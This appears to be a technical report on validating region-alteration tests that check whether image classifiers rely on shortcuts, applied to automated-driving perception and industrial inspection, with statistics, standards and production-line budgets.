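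One method that Hesse and colleagues examined, by Goyal and colleagues, does alter internal values, by swapping cells between the feature maps of two birds. With VGG-16, an average of 1.65 swaps per pair involved cells with no part in common, such as one showing an eye and one showing a neck, when the birds had the same pose and differed in one part. The average rose to 2.75 when the birds differed in several parts. Some of these swaps may have worked because cells also contain information about their surroundings, but such swaps are poor explanations either way. The tester should therefore take replacement cells from a known, matching position rather than let a search choose them.

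Explanation methods that work with any network consistently scored better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and their ranking changed between networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) criticises the habit of choosing the strongest classifier first and then adding an explanation method as if its quality did not depend on the classifier. The paper covers heatmaps for defects on silicon wafers, using a benchmark of 172,950 labelled wafer maps. A region test validated on VGG-16 likewise needs to be validated again before anyone uses it on a different architecture.

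### Random weights

A check that takes much less work is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the first layer. They compared the heatmaps before and after each step.

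Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharp and convincing pictures, stayed almost the same even when the network's trained weights had been randomized. They behaved much like an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a network. For two other methods, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map.

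In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits for these networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same kinds of check to detectors, which matter for driving. Both papers tested only heatmaps.

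A region test runs the network's own head, so its output must depend on the weights to some extent. Even so, random weights reveal a weakness. Suppose the differences between two classes' weights in the example head are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The typical change in the lead from altering region $R$ is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{196}\,\Bigl\lVert\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\bigl(a(i,j)-b(i,j)\bigr)\Bigr\rVert$$

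where $a(i,j)$ and $b(i,j)$ are the lists of 512 original and replacement values at a cell. If the activations at a crack change twice as much as those at a patch of plain metal, the crack will typically have twice the effect, even though this head has learned nothing about cracks.

The tester should run the test with perhaps 100 random heads and compare the average effect of the defect region with that of the control region. If the defect region's effect is 2 times the control region's with random heads and 2.1 times with the trained head, the apparent importance of the defect comes almost entirely from the strength of its activations. The tester can also use the shuffled-label check. In a network trained on shuffled labels, removing a crack from a new image should raise the "not OK" score about as often as it lowers it.

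### Changes of the same size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, provide the most useful check on internal alterations. They replaced the output of one network block with its average and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images. To find out whether the loss came from the missing content or just from the disturbance, they repeated each alteration with its channels shuffled. The shuffled change is equally large and occurs in the same place, but is unrelated to what the block had calculated.

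In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference between the real and shuffled alterations was −0.044 to +0.016 points, so almost any change of the same size would have done the same damage. The check can detect the effect of an alteration's content, because in DeiT-Small, a transformer, the real alteration reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. Kousar and Zia caution that the difference in MambaVision is small partly because removing its blocks does little damage.

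They altered whole blocks at every position in the image, and none of the networks was a standard convolutional one. The method is nevertheless easy to apply to a region:

$$a'(i,j)=a(i,j)+\Pi\bigl(b(i,j)-a(i,j)\bigr)\qquad\text{for }(i,j)\in R$$

Here $\Pi$ reorders the channels in the same way for every cell and image. If the real alteration changes three channels by −4, 0 and +1, a shuffled one might change them by 0, +1 and −4. Like normally distributed noise, this can produce negative activations in a rectified layer, so the shuffled change may do more damage than it should. Kousar and Zia also used real activations from randomly chosen images as a comparison, which avoids this problem.

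Comparing the selected units with one random set isn't enough, because the effects of random sets vary widely. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), switching off 140 selected channels reduced a network's response to visual illusions by 43.8%. Switching off random sets of 140 channels reduced it by 4.7% on average across 500 sets, but 95% of the results fell between a 21.4% increase and a 28.2% reduction. A tester who tried only one random set could therefore have badly misjudged how much the selected channels stood out. These networks remove noise from images rather than classify them, but tests of classifiers need many random sets for the same reason.

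### Bosch's generator and the problem of circularity

Bosch has proposed a way to check a relevance map on the production line, without planted cases. In its US application 2021/0390337, *Plausibilization of the output of an image classifier having a generator* (2021), the procedure is as follows:

1. The classifier labels the image, and a heatmap method marks the parts that seem relevant.
2. A threshold divides the image into a relevant and a less relevant area.
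3. An image generator learns to produce versions of the image that the classifier labels differently, while changing the less relevant area as little as possible.
4. The outcome of this training gives a quality measure for the map.

If $M$ is 1 in the relevant area and 0 elsewhere, and $m(x')$ is the margin of the original class in the modified image $x'$, one way to write the generator's goal is

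$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert(1-M)\odot(x'-x)\rVert+\lambda\max(m(x'),0)$$

The application proposes setting $\lambda$, the weight for changing the class, just high enough to change the label. If changes inside the relevant area are enough to change the label, the map is more believable.

Bosch's example is a screw nut with a crack and a lump of excess material. The first map highlights only the crack. The generator removes it, but the classifier still outputs "not OK", and a new map highlights the lump. A second generator removes the lump, and the classifier outputs "OK". The procedure has found two redundant defects, where a single map showed only one. Depending on the quality measure, the system could send a part for manual inspection.

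Bosch recognises that an artificial pixel pattern can change a label without telling an inspector anything useful. But the generator trains against the classifier being tested, so it may learn to produce such patterns. A generator with enough freedom could probably change the label from within almost any area, and the test would then confirm a wrong map as readily as a right one. If the generator fails to change the label, the map may be wrong, or the generator may be too limited to remove the defect.

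An untested generator therefore can't establish that a map is right. To avoid this circularity, researchers can give the generator deliberately wrong maps, such as one that marks a patch of plain metal. If it changes the label about as often with wrong maps as with right ones, its results can't show whether a map is right. They should also test the generator on networks with a planted shortcut, where the right map is known. The application reports no such trials. Its generator alters pixels rather than internal units, but the same circularity arises whenever someone uses one unvalidated test to approve another.

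### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose the tester runs 300 independent planted cases and the test misses none. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%$$

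If a test of $n$ cases produces no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$. With one miss in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two, to about 2.1%. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

The limit of 1% assumes that the cases are independent. If they are 300 images from a single network with a single mark, the limit applies only to that network and mark. If they are instead 10 images from each of 30 networks with different shortcuts, and results within a network have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for related images shows that the 300 cases count as only about 55 independent ones, and the limit is about 5%. Adding another network with a different shortcut therefore helps more than adding images from the same networks.

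The limit also depends on which cases the tester chose. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which covers how to evaluate internal alterations statistically, points out that any reported figure is an average over a population of tests. A miss rate measured on large, dark marks does not apply to faint reflections, so the report has to describe how the tester selected the cues, regions and images.

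Measuring the test's false-alarm rate requires clean cases. If 15 of 300 clean cases produce an alarm, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 8%.

### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if shortcuts are rare. Suppose that 1% of decisions rest on a shortcut, and that the test detects 90% of these but also raises an alarm for 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 decisions:

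| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rests on a shortcut | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Decision doesn't | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of decisions that rest on a shortcut, $s$ the share of these that the test detects and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

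The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. As that rate goes from 3% to 8%, the interval calculated above, the share falls from about 23% to 10%. Detecting every shortcut would raise the share only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

The share of shortcuts matters just as much, and the tester rarely knows it:

| Decisions that rest on a shortcut | Real alarms with 5% false alarms | Real alarms with 0.5% false alarms |
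|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |

This problem does not show up in a validation set where shortcuts were planted in half the cases, because 95% of the same test's alarms would be real there. The tester should therefore report misses and false alarms separately and calculate what share of alarms would be real under the expected conditions of use.

One way to reduce false alarms is to count an alarm only if it occurs with both of two kinds of replacement value. If the two results were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.25% and the detection rate from 90% to 81%, so 77% of alarms would be real. But leakage between cells affects both results, so they will not be fully independent, and the combined rates need to be measured on planted cases.

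In this example, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. Only 10 of the 9,415 decisions without an alarm (about 0.1%) rest on a shortcut, compared with 1% before the test.

### Acceptance criteria

Before using the test, the engineers should agree on conditions that it has to meet. The exact figures depend on how serious an error would be, but the list should cover the following points:

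1. The alarm rule and all thresholds are fixed before the final validation. For example, an alarm might require that altering the suspected region lowers the margin by at least half and by more than 95 of 100 size-matched changes do. Engineers can adjust the rule on one group of planted cases, but must measure misses and false alarms on another.
2. The upper confidence limits for misses and false alarms, and not just the observed rates, stay below the agreed maximum.
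3. Results agree across neighbouring layers with low leakage, at least two kinds of replacement, and networks trained from different random seeds. The engineers decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable.
4. The effect of altering the region grows with the network's confirmed reliance on it.
5. Rare classes and small defects have their own figures. If only 10 of 300 planted cases involve hairline cracks, no misses among them is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26% for such cracks.
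6. The engineers repeat the validation after retraining, compression or a change of camera.

A tester also needs a threshold for declaring a region irrelevant, because the lack of a significant difference may only mean that there were too few images. Kousar and Zia choose a margin in advance and accept two effects as equal only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within it. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. If, among 200 images, 6 flip only when the tester alters the suspected region and 4 flip only when the tester alters the control region, the interval runs from about −2 to +4 points, and the region passes as irrelevant. With 40 images and one such flip for each region, the observed difference is zero, but the interval runs from −6 to +6 points, so the result is inconclusive.

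The validation needs to be repeated after retraining, compression or a change of camera, because each can affect the test even if accuracy stays the same. After retraining, channel 212 may respond to something different, so the channels selected in the old network are no longer a valid choice. Compression removes weights or stores them less precisely, which can change the margins and how evenly the evidence is spread over channels. If the vehicle or inspection station uses the compressed version, the test should run on that version. A new camera changes the activations, so the stored means and contrast images no longer match. Keeping a small set of planted cases makes it practical to repeat the validation.

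Engineers should reject the test for a given network if it raises alarms about as often for the clean version as for the one with the planted shortcut. They should also reject it if shuffled changes of the same size flip the class as often as the real alteration, because the test then measures only disturbance. The test also fails if the defect region stands out from the control region just as clearly with a random head, or if the measured effect shrinks as reliance on the region grows. If the conclusion regularly depends on whether the replacement values are zeros or come from a real image, the tester has no basis for choosing the more convenient answer. If engineers change a threshold after seeing the final results, the validation is no longer valid and they need new planted cases.

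## Using the test in vehicle development and on a production line

Engineers can use a validated region test before releasing a vehicle, when comparing versions of a network, after an incident, or on board while the vehicle drives. In a factory, they can run it during development or on the production line, where only a few milliseconds per part are available for extra calculation.

### Reported use so far

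The most direct evidence of industrial interest is Munoz Delgado's Bosch patent on overwriting feature maps. In the driving version of the method, the system compares the image area that determined the label with the area known to matter in that traffic situation, and uses the result to grade the classifier. The patent reports no deployment in a vehicle or a factory.

Published research on automated driving adds little. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) examined two surveys of explanation methods in this field, including one that covers 84 papers. SHAP, which ranks input features by their contribution to the output, was the most common method in those papers. Methods that model causes and effects, which are more like a region test, did not appear at any stage of development in either survey. This is only weak evidence about what carmakers do, because companies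 rarely publish their internal tests.

### Before release and between versions

Before release, engineers have large sets of labelled recordings and enough time to run every control. They can test each suspected cue, such as pavements or parked cars, in all the images that contain it and sort the results by place, weather and distance. Suppose that altering the pavement halves the margin of "pedestrian" in 30% of images from one city but only 2% of images from elsewhere. The engineers then know to look for the cause in that city's images, and can collect more images there that show pedestrians away from pavements. A false alarm at this stage wastes a few hours of work.

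The test can also reveal a difference between two versions of a network that doesn't show in their accuracy. In an invented example, version A labels 97.8% of the test images correctly and version B 98.1%, but altering the pavement typically removes 10% of the margin in A and 45% in B. Version B may therefore do worse on roads without pavements, despite its higher accuracy on the test set.

For a fair comparison, the engineers should use the same images, regions and layer for both versions. They should alter all channels, since a selection made for one version isn't valid for the other, and recalculate the replacement values with each version. If the two versions have the same architecture, leakage between cells should affect both similarly, so the difference between their results is probably more reliable than either result alone.

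### After an incident

Suppose a vehicle failed to detect a person on a motorway. The usual removal test can't help because there is no "pedestrian" label to remove. Engineers can instead keep the person's cells and replace the surrounding cells with those from a street with a pavement. If the label changes to "pedestrian", the motorway surroundings may have suppressed the detection. The engineers should also make the same replacement in an image of that motorway without the person, to check that the pavement alone doesn't produce the label.

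An experiment by Priyadershi and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to find a cause without intervening. They altered 1,996 driving clips in known ways, such as changing the brightness, and recorded how a driving system responded. A model used to infer the type of alteration from the system's later signals was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common type. In one clip, a brightness change shifted the planned path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the possible causes.

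A region test alters the network's internal units directly, so engineers don't have to infer a cause from later signals. But it only works for causes with a position in the image, which rules out a change in brightness that affects every cell. It also tests only the network, and an accident may have had more to do with the vehicle's speed or braking.

The engineers need the original camera images and the exact software version to repeat the decision. According to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, new United Nations rules cover in-service monitoring, event reporting and data storage. A recorder that stores only the system's status and outputs would not be enough for a region test.

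### On-board monitoring

Running the test in a moving vehicle is much harder to justify than using it for development or incident analysis. A vehicle has to respond within a fraction of a second, usually without access to the correct label, whereas engineers working offline can repeat the test if a result is doubtful, look up the correct label and wait for new images.

Running the test while driving takes a lot of computation. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 ms to process each one. If an image contains 15 objects and the test needs 63 runs of the head per object, the vehicle's computer has to complete 945 runs per image, or 28,350 a second. Braking at every false alarm would also be dangerous, because even a test that covers only one object per image and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of cases produces 540 an hour.

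The test also needs a region, and a network that misses a pedestrian doesn't provide one. In *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, a plan for doctoral research at the Technical University of Munich and the supplier Continental, Keser (2023) notes that a separate checker that starts only when the network reports an object can catch false detections but not missed ones. He proposes building the checker into the network to address this. He also wrote that the explanation methods he knew of could not run in real time, though faster hardware may have changed that since then.

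A more modest on-board use is to run the test on a few images and save the alarms for engineers, without affecting the driving. This helps engineers find useful recordings, and a false alarm only takes up storage and an engineer's time.

### Detectors, video and other sensors

Much of the network output in a vehicle comes from detectors, not classifiers. A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, so the tester has to match the boxes from before and after the alteration. One possible rule is to treat two boxes as the same object if they have the same class and an intersection over union of at least 0.5. A box that disappears, changes class or moves too far is then the equivalent of a flip. Many detectors also use several feature maps at different scales, so altering the pedestrian's cells in only one map leaves information about the pedestrian in the others.

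In video, earlier images can hide the effect of an alteration. If a tracking program has followed a pedestrian for two seconds, it may keep the pedestrian on its list even when the detector misses them in one image. The tester should therefore restart the tracker before the test and alter the region in every image, moving the altered region with the object. If the network stores feature maps from earlier images, the tester should alter those in the same way.

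The time of the first detection is often more informative than the label in a single image. Suppose the system normally detects a pedestrian at 45 metres, but only at 20 metres when the tester alters the pavement throughout the recording. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop, so the system eventually gives the same label, but too late for the car to stop before reaching the pedestrian.

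Averages over video frames can also hide a shortcut. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the safety argument for a traffic sign detector. One requirement is to find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. If this is an average over all signs, a detector could meet the requirement without ever finding one sign in 20, perhaps because of an unusual background. Hawkins derives the requirement from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so engineers should also count the results sign by sign.

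When a camera network misses an object, its output gives the tester no region to test, but other sensors can supply one. If lidar detects an object on the road where the camera network detects nothing, the tester knows which cells to examine. Keser cites several methods that compare detections from different sensors. For on-board monitoring, such a comparison is simpler than a region test and more directly relevant to safety.

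Some networks combine camera and lidar data before they produce a detection. Altering only the camera's feature map at one position tests whether the network needs the camera there. If the detection doesn't change, the lidar data may be enough on its own, so the tester should alter each sensor's features separately and then both together.

### What the road-vehicle standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are relevant here. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns malfunctions such as a memory fault that corrupts a network's weights. ISO has sent its members a draft to replace the 2018 edition of Part 6, which covers software.

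ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance rather than by such a fault. A shortcut normally belongs in this category, since the network runs exactly as its developers built it.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. Its contents list and introduction don't mention a region test. According to the introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO's official summary adds that the document doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

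According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and confidence that it has no unintended functions or properties. They must test components separately where possible, as well as in the complete AI system, and every component test needs pass and fail criteria. A region test is relevant to unintended properties because it checks for ones such as relying on the pavement to recognise people.

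Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for the chip company NVIDIA, went further and derived 19 criteria for explanations from these three standards and AMLAS, a University of York guide to assuring machine learning. They checked whether the output of six kinds of explanation is of the right type for each criterion. A method scores 2 if it satisfies a criterion, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it fails. For each stage of a system's life, they compared the best causal method with the best of the others:

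$$\Delta=\frac{\text{best causal score}-\text{best other score}}{2\times\text{number of criteria}}$$

On the four criteria for hazard identification, the best causal method scored 8 and the best other method scored 3, a gap of 5/8, or 62.5%. The gap was 50% for data management and for incident investigation, but causal methods had no advantage in on-board monitoring.

Priyadershi and colleagues did not score a region test. It would probably do well on the criterion requiring a measured effect, because it shows how far the margin moves after an alteration. It would do badly on the criterion requiring a complete chain from a condition on the road to hazardous behaviour, because it covers only the link between a region and the network's output. The scores also depend on a strict reading of the word "causal" in the standards, and they acknowledge that causal methods would have less of an advantage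 under other readings. A method can also produce the right type of output without giving a correct answer. Under their strictest setting, the causal model they fitted to the driving clips found an effect for only three of the seven types of alteration.

The standards are likely to change, since ISO has marked both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is a project to set general requirements for any AI technology, with more detailed parts to follow. In June 2026, work began on a technical report listed as DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. A specific test would fit more naturally in that report than in a list of general requirements.

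### UN and EU rules on automated driving

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum adopted two regulations because countries belong to different UN agreements on vehicles. Countries in one agreement recognise each other's approvals, while each country in the other has to write the rules into its own law.

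Both the UN rules and ISO/PAS 8800 rely on a safety case, a structured argument for safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as an evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market, rather than a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for one of the regulations also requires simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after vehicles enter service. The FIA, a motoring federation, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and not a final validation of the technology.

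The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated driving systems since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to vehicles that need this kind of approval, but the European Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

### Supporting one claim in a safety case

A region test can support a narrow claim, such as "the surroundings do not determine whether the network recognises a clearly visible stop sign". That claim could be useful for the detector in Hawkins's example, which is meant for UK roads but was trained on roughly 52,000 images from Germany. Hawkins describes removing signs that don't exist in the UK, but the remaining images still show German roadsides, usually with the signs on the right instead of the left.

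The engineers could keep the cells of each sign and replace the rest with cells from UK roads, placing the signs where UK drivers would find them. An image fails if both of two kinds of replacement value make the detector miss the stop sign. If none of 150 images from 150 different places fails, the failure rate is at most about 2.0% at 95% confidence. If the test detected only 90% of the planted shortcuts during validation, a more cautious limit is 2.0%/0.9, or about 2.2%.

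The safety case should include this limit, the conditions under which it holds, such as the sizes of the signs, the weather and the version of the network, and any results that contradict the claim. A claim that the detector finds signs in fog needs separate evidence. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a clause on confidence in software tools, which would presumably apply to the program that runs the region test.

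After an alarm, the engineers need to decide what happens to the driving function, the model and the training data:

| Where the alarm occurs | Driving function | Model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Exclude the affected conditions until the flaw is fixed | Hold the release and confirm the flaw with new or edited images | Collect examples without the suspected cue |
| Comparison of versions | Keep the approved version in use | Hold the new version | Check which images the developers added or removed |
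| Incident analysis | Restrict the function in similar conditions if other recordings show the same flaw | Test every version in service | Keep some similar cases for testing and use others for training |
| On board | Don't brake because of the alarm alone; rely on the other sensors and the normal safety functions | Leave it unchanged during the drive | Save the recording for labelling |

### A time budget for a production line

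At 20 parts a second, a new part arrives every 50 ms. If the tester alters one region and 20 control regions, with three kinds of replacement value for each, the head has to run 21 × 3 = 63 times. At 1 ms each, one after another, these runs take 63 ms, which is longer than the 50 ms between parts.

A short queue doesn't solve the problem, because the processor needs 1.26 seconds of calculation for every second of production. In an hour, 72,000 parts arrive and the processor can test about 57,000, which leaves a backlog of almost 15,000. The budget is even tighter if taking and classifying the image uses 15 of the 50 ms on the same processor. The following options use invented timings:

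| Option | Average time per part | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 runs, one after another | 63 ms | Doesn't fit |
| All 63 runs in one batch | 8 ms | Needs a suitable graphics processor |
| Five control regions instead of 20 | 18 ms | Weaker comparison |
| Every tenth part | 6.3 ms | Misses most isolated problems |
| Only the 2% of parts with the smallest margins | 1.3 ms | Misses confident errors |

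Batching is usually the best option because a graphics processor can run the head on many altered feature maps at once. Storing 63 copies of the conv5_3 map at four bytes per unit takes only about 25 MB. The factory should measure the time on its own equipment, since a batch may take longer if the head is complex or the alteration is in an early layer. The example network's head is linear, so the tester can calculate the new scores from the class activation maps without running the head.

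Using fewer controls saves time but makes a chance result more likely. If the region is no more important than the controls, it has a 1 in 21 chance of producing a larger effect than all 20 of them. With five controls, the chance rises to 1 in 6. Dropping one of the three kinds of replacement instead reduces the time to 42 ms, which fits the available time only if the processor is running nothing else.

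Sampling works well for problems that persist, such as a new holder. If the holder causes an alarm in 5% of parts and the factory tests two parts a second, the first alarm comes after about ten seconds on average. By then, about 200 parts have passed. Testing doubtful parts focuses on the cases most likely to be wrong, but a network that relies on a shortcut can have a very large margin, so the factory should also test a random sample of the rest.

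When the factory tests single parts this way, it can also use the time they take to travel from the camera to the sorting gate. If a part takes 400 ms to reach the gate, a test result that arrives after 100 ms still leaves time to divert it. The test then needs its own processor to avoid delaying the classification of the next part.

A good part has no defect to use as the region. The tester can instead choose the area the inspection is supposed to cover, such as a solder joint, and insert cells from a part with a known defect in that position. If the label remains "OK", the network may be unable to detect that defect there.

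### Measurement-system analysis and golden samples

Factories use measurement-system analysis to find out how much of the variation in a result comes from the measurement and how much from the parts. The same analysis can show whether a region test is stable. The factory has to remove the part from the holder, put it back and take a new photograph, then repeat this at other inspection stations. Running the software twice on one stored image is of little use, because it should give the same result each time.

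Suppose the factory does this with a set of cracked parts and records how far the margin drops when the tester alters the crack. The drop has a standard deviation of 0.2 between repeated photographs, 0.3 between stations and 0.8 between parts. If these sources are independent, the measurement's share of the total standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2}}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2+0.8^2}}\approx 41\%$$

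The automotive industry usually treats more than 30% as unacceptable. Above that level, the factory should look for a cause, such as a region slightly out of position at one station, before it relies on differences between parts.

A golden sample is a reference part whose condition the factory knows. Many factories run such parts through an inspection station at the start of a shift and check that the station labels them correctly. The region test can add an early warning. If a cracked golden sample still gets the label "not OK", but the influence of the crack has fallen by half and that of the holder has risen, something has changed. The factory should keep golden samples out of the training data. It should also use several of them, because a single part represents only one kind of crack and may get dirty or worn.

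A second imaging method can check the classifier as well as locate the region. Munoz Delgado's patent claims a way to grade the classifier by comparing the area that determined the label with the area that another imaging method identifies as relevant on the same part. The patent also mentions an existing inspection machine that photographs an object under many kinds of lighting and calculates the shape of its surface. If the second method is too slow for every part, the factory can use it on parts that trigger an alarm and on a random sample.

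### EU duties for an inspection classifier

A classifier that only sorts finished parts will usually fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which covers AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. Even a classifier that inspects brake parts isn't a component of the brake, although product liability law and the customer's quality requirements still apply.

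If the same camera also protects workers, for example by stopping a robot when a hand comes too close, the system performs a safety function. The manufacturer then has to check its duties under both the AI Act and the EU Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has stricter assessment rules for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The AI Act has a separate timetable, and its current consolidated text gives the dates.

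Outside these legal duties, the factory can consult ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification that isn't limited to one industry. It gives guidance on making AI systems explainable throughout their life cycle, including during verification.

### What to do after an alarm on the line

A single alarm is a reason to inspect the part again, but repeated alarms at the same position suggest a problem with the station or the model.

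| Alarm | Part | Model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part labelled "OK" | Hold it for manual inspection | Leave it unchanged and record the alarm | Save the image with the inspector's verdict |
| One part labelled "not OK" | Keep it out of the good parts and re-inspect it before scrapping | Leave it unchanged and record the alarm | Save the image with the inspector's verdict |
| Repeated alarms at one position | Hold the parts made since the last successful golden-sample check | Switch to manual inspection or a validated earlier version | Check whether the cue occurs mainly in one class |
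| A golden sample fails the region test | Hold new parts until the factory finds the cause | Check the camera, lamp and holder before retraining | Add images only after confirming what changed |

The number of manual inspectors also limits how many alarms a factory can handle. At 72,000 parts an hour, testing every part with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would send 360 good decisions an hour for review. Testing one part in ten would reduce this to 36.

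After retraining, the factory should repeat the accuracy, robustness and region tests on images that the developers didn't use to correct the problem. If it reuses the correction images, the network may pass only because it has learned to handle those particular images.

### Why a pass cannot make up for another failed test

A region test shows whether part of the image influences the label, not whether the label is correct. A network can rely entirely on a stop sign and still misread it in fog. In Hawkins's example, the detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which accounts for missed signs, false detections and box position. The selected model did so up to a haze level of 0.5. If it had failed at a haze level that the vehicle has to handle, it would have been unsafe even if a region test had shown that it used the sign.

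Allowing one test to replace another also makes it easier for a bad model to pass. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing the accuracy test and a 10% chance of passing the region test, and the results are independent. Its chance of acceptance is 0.5% if it must pass both tests, but 14.5% if passing either is enough.

The region test should therefore only add reasons for holding a model back. If it raises an alarm, a model may need investigation even if it passes the accuracy and robustness tests. Passing the region test must not justify putting a model that fails either of those tests into a vehicle or onto a production line.
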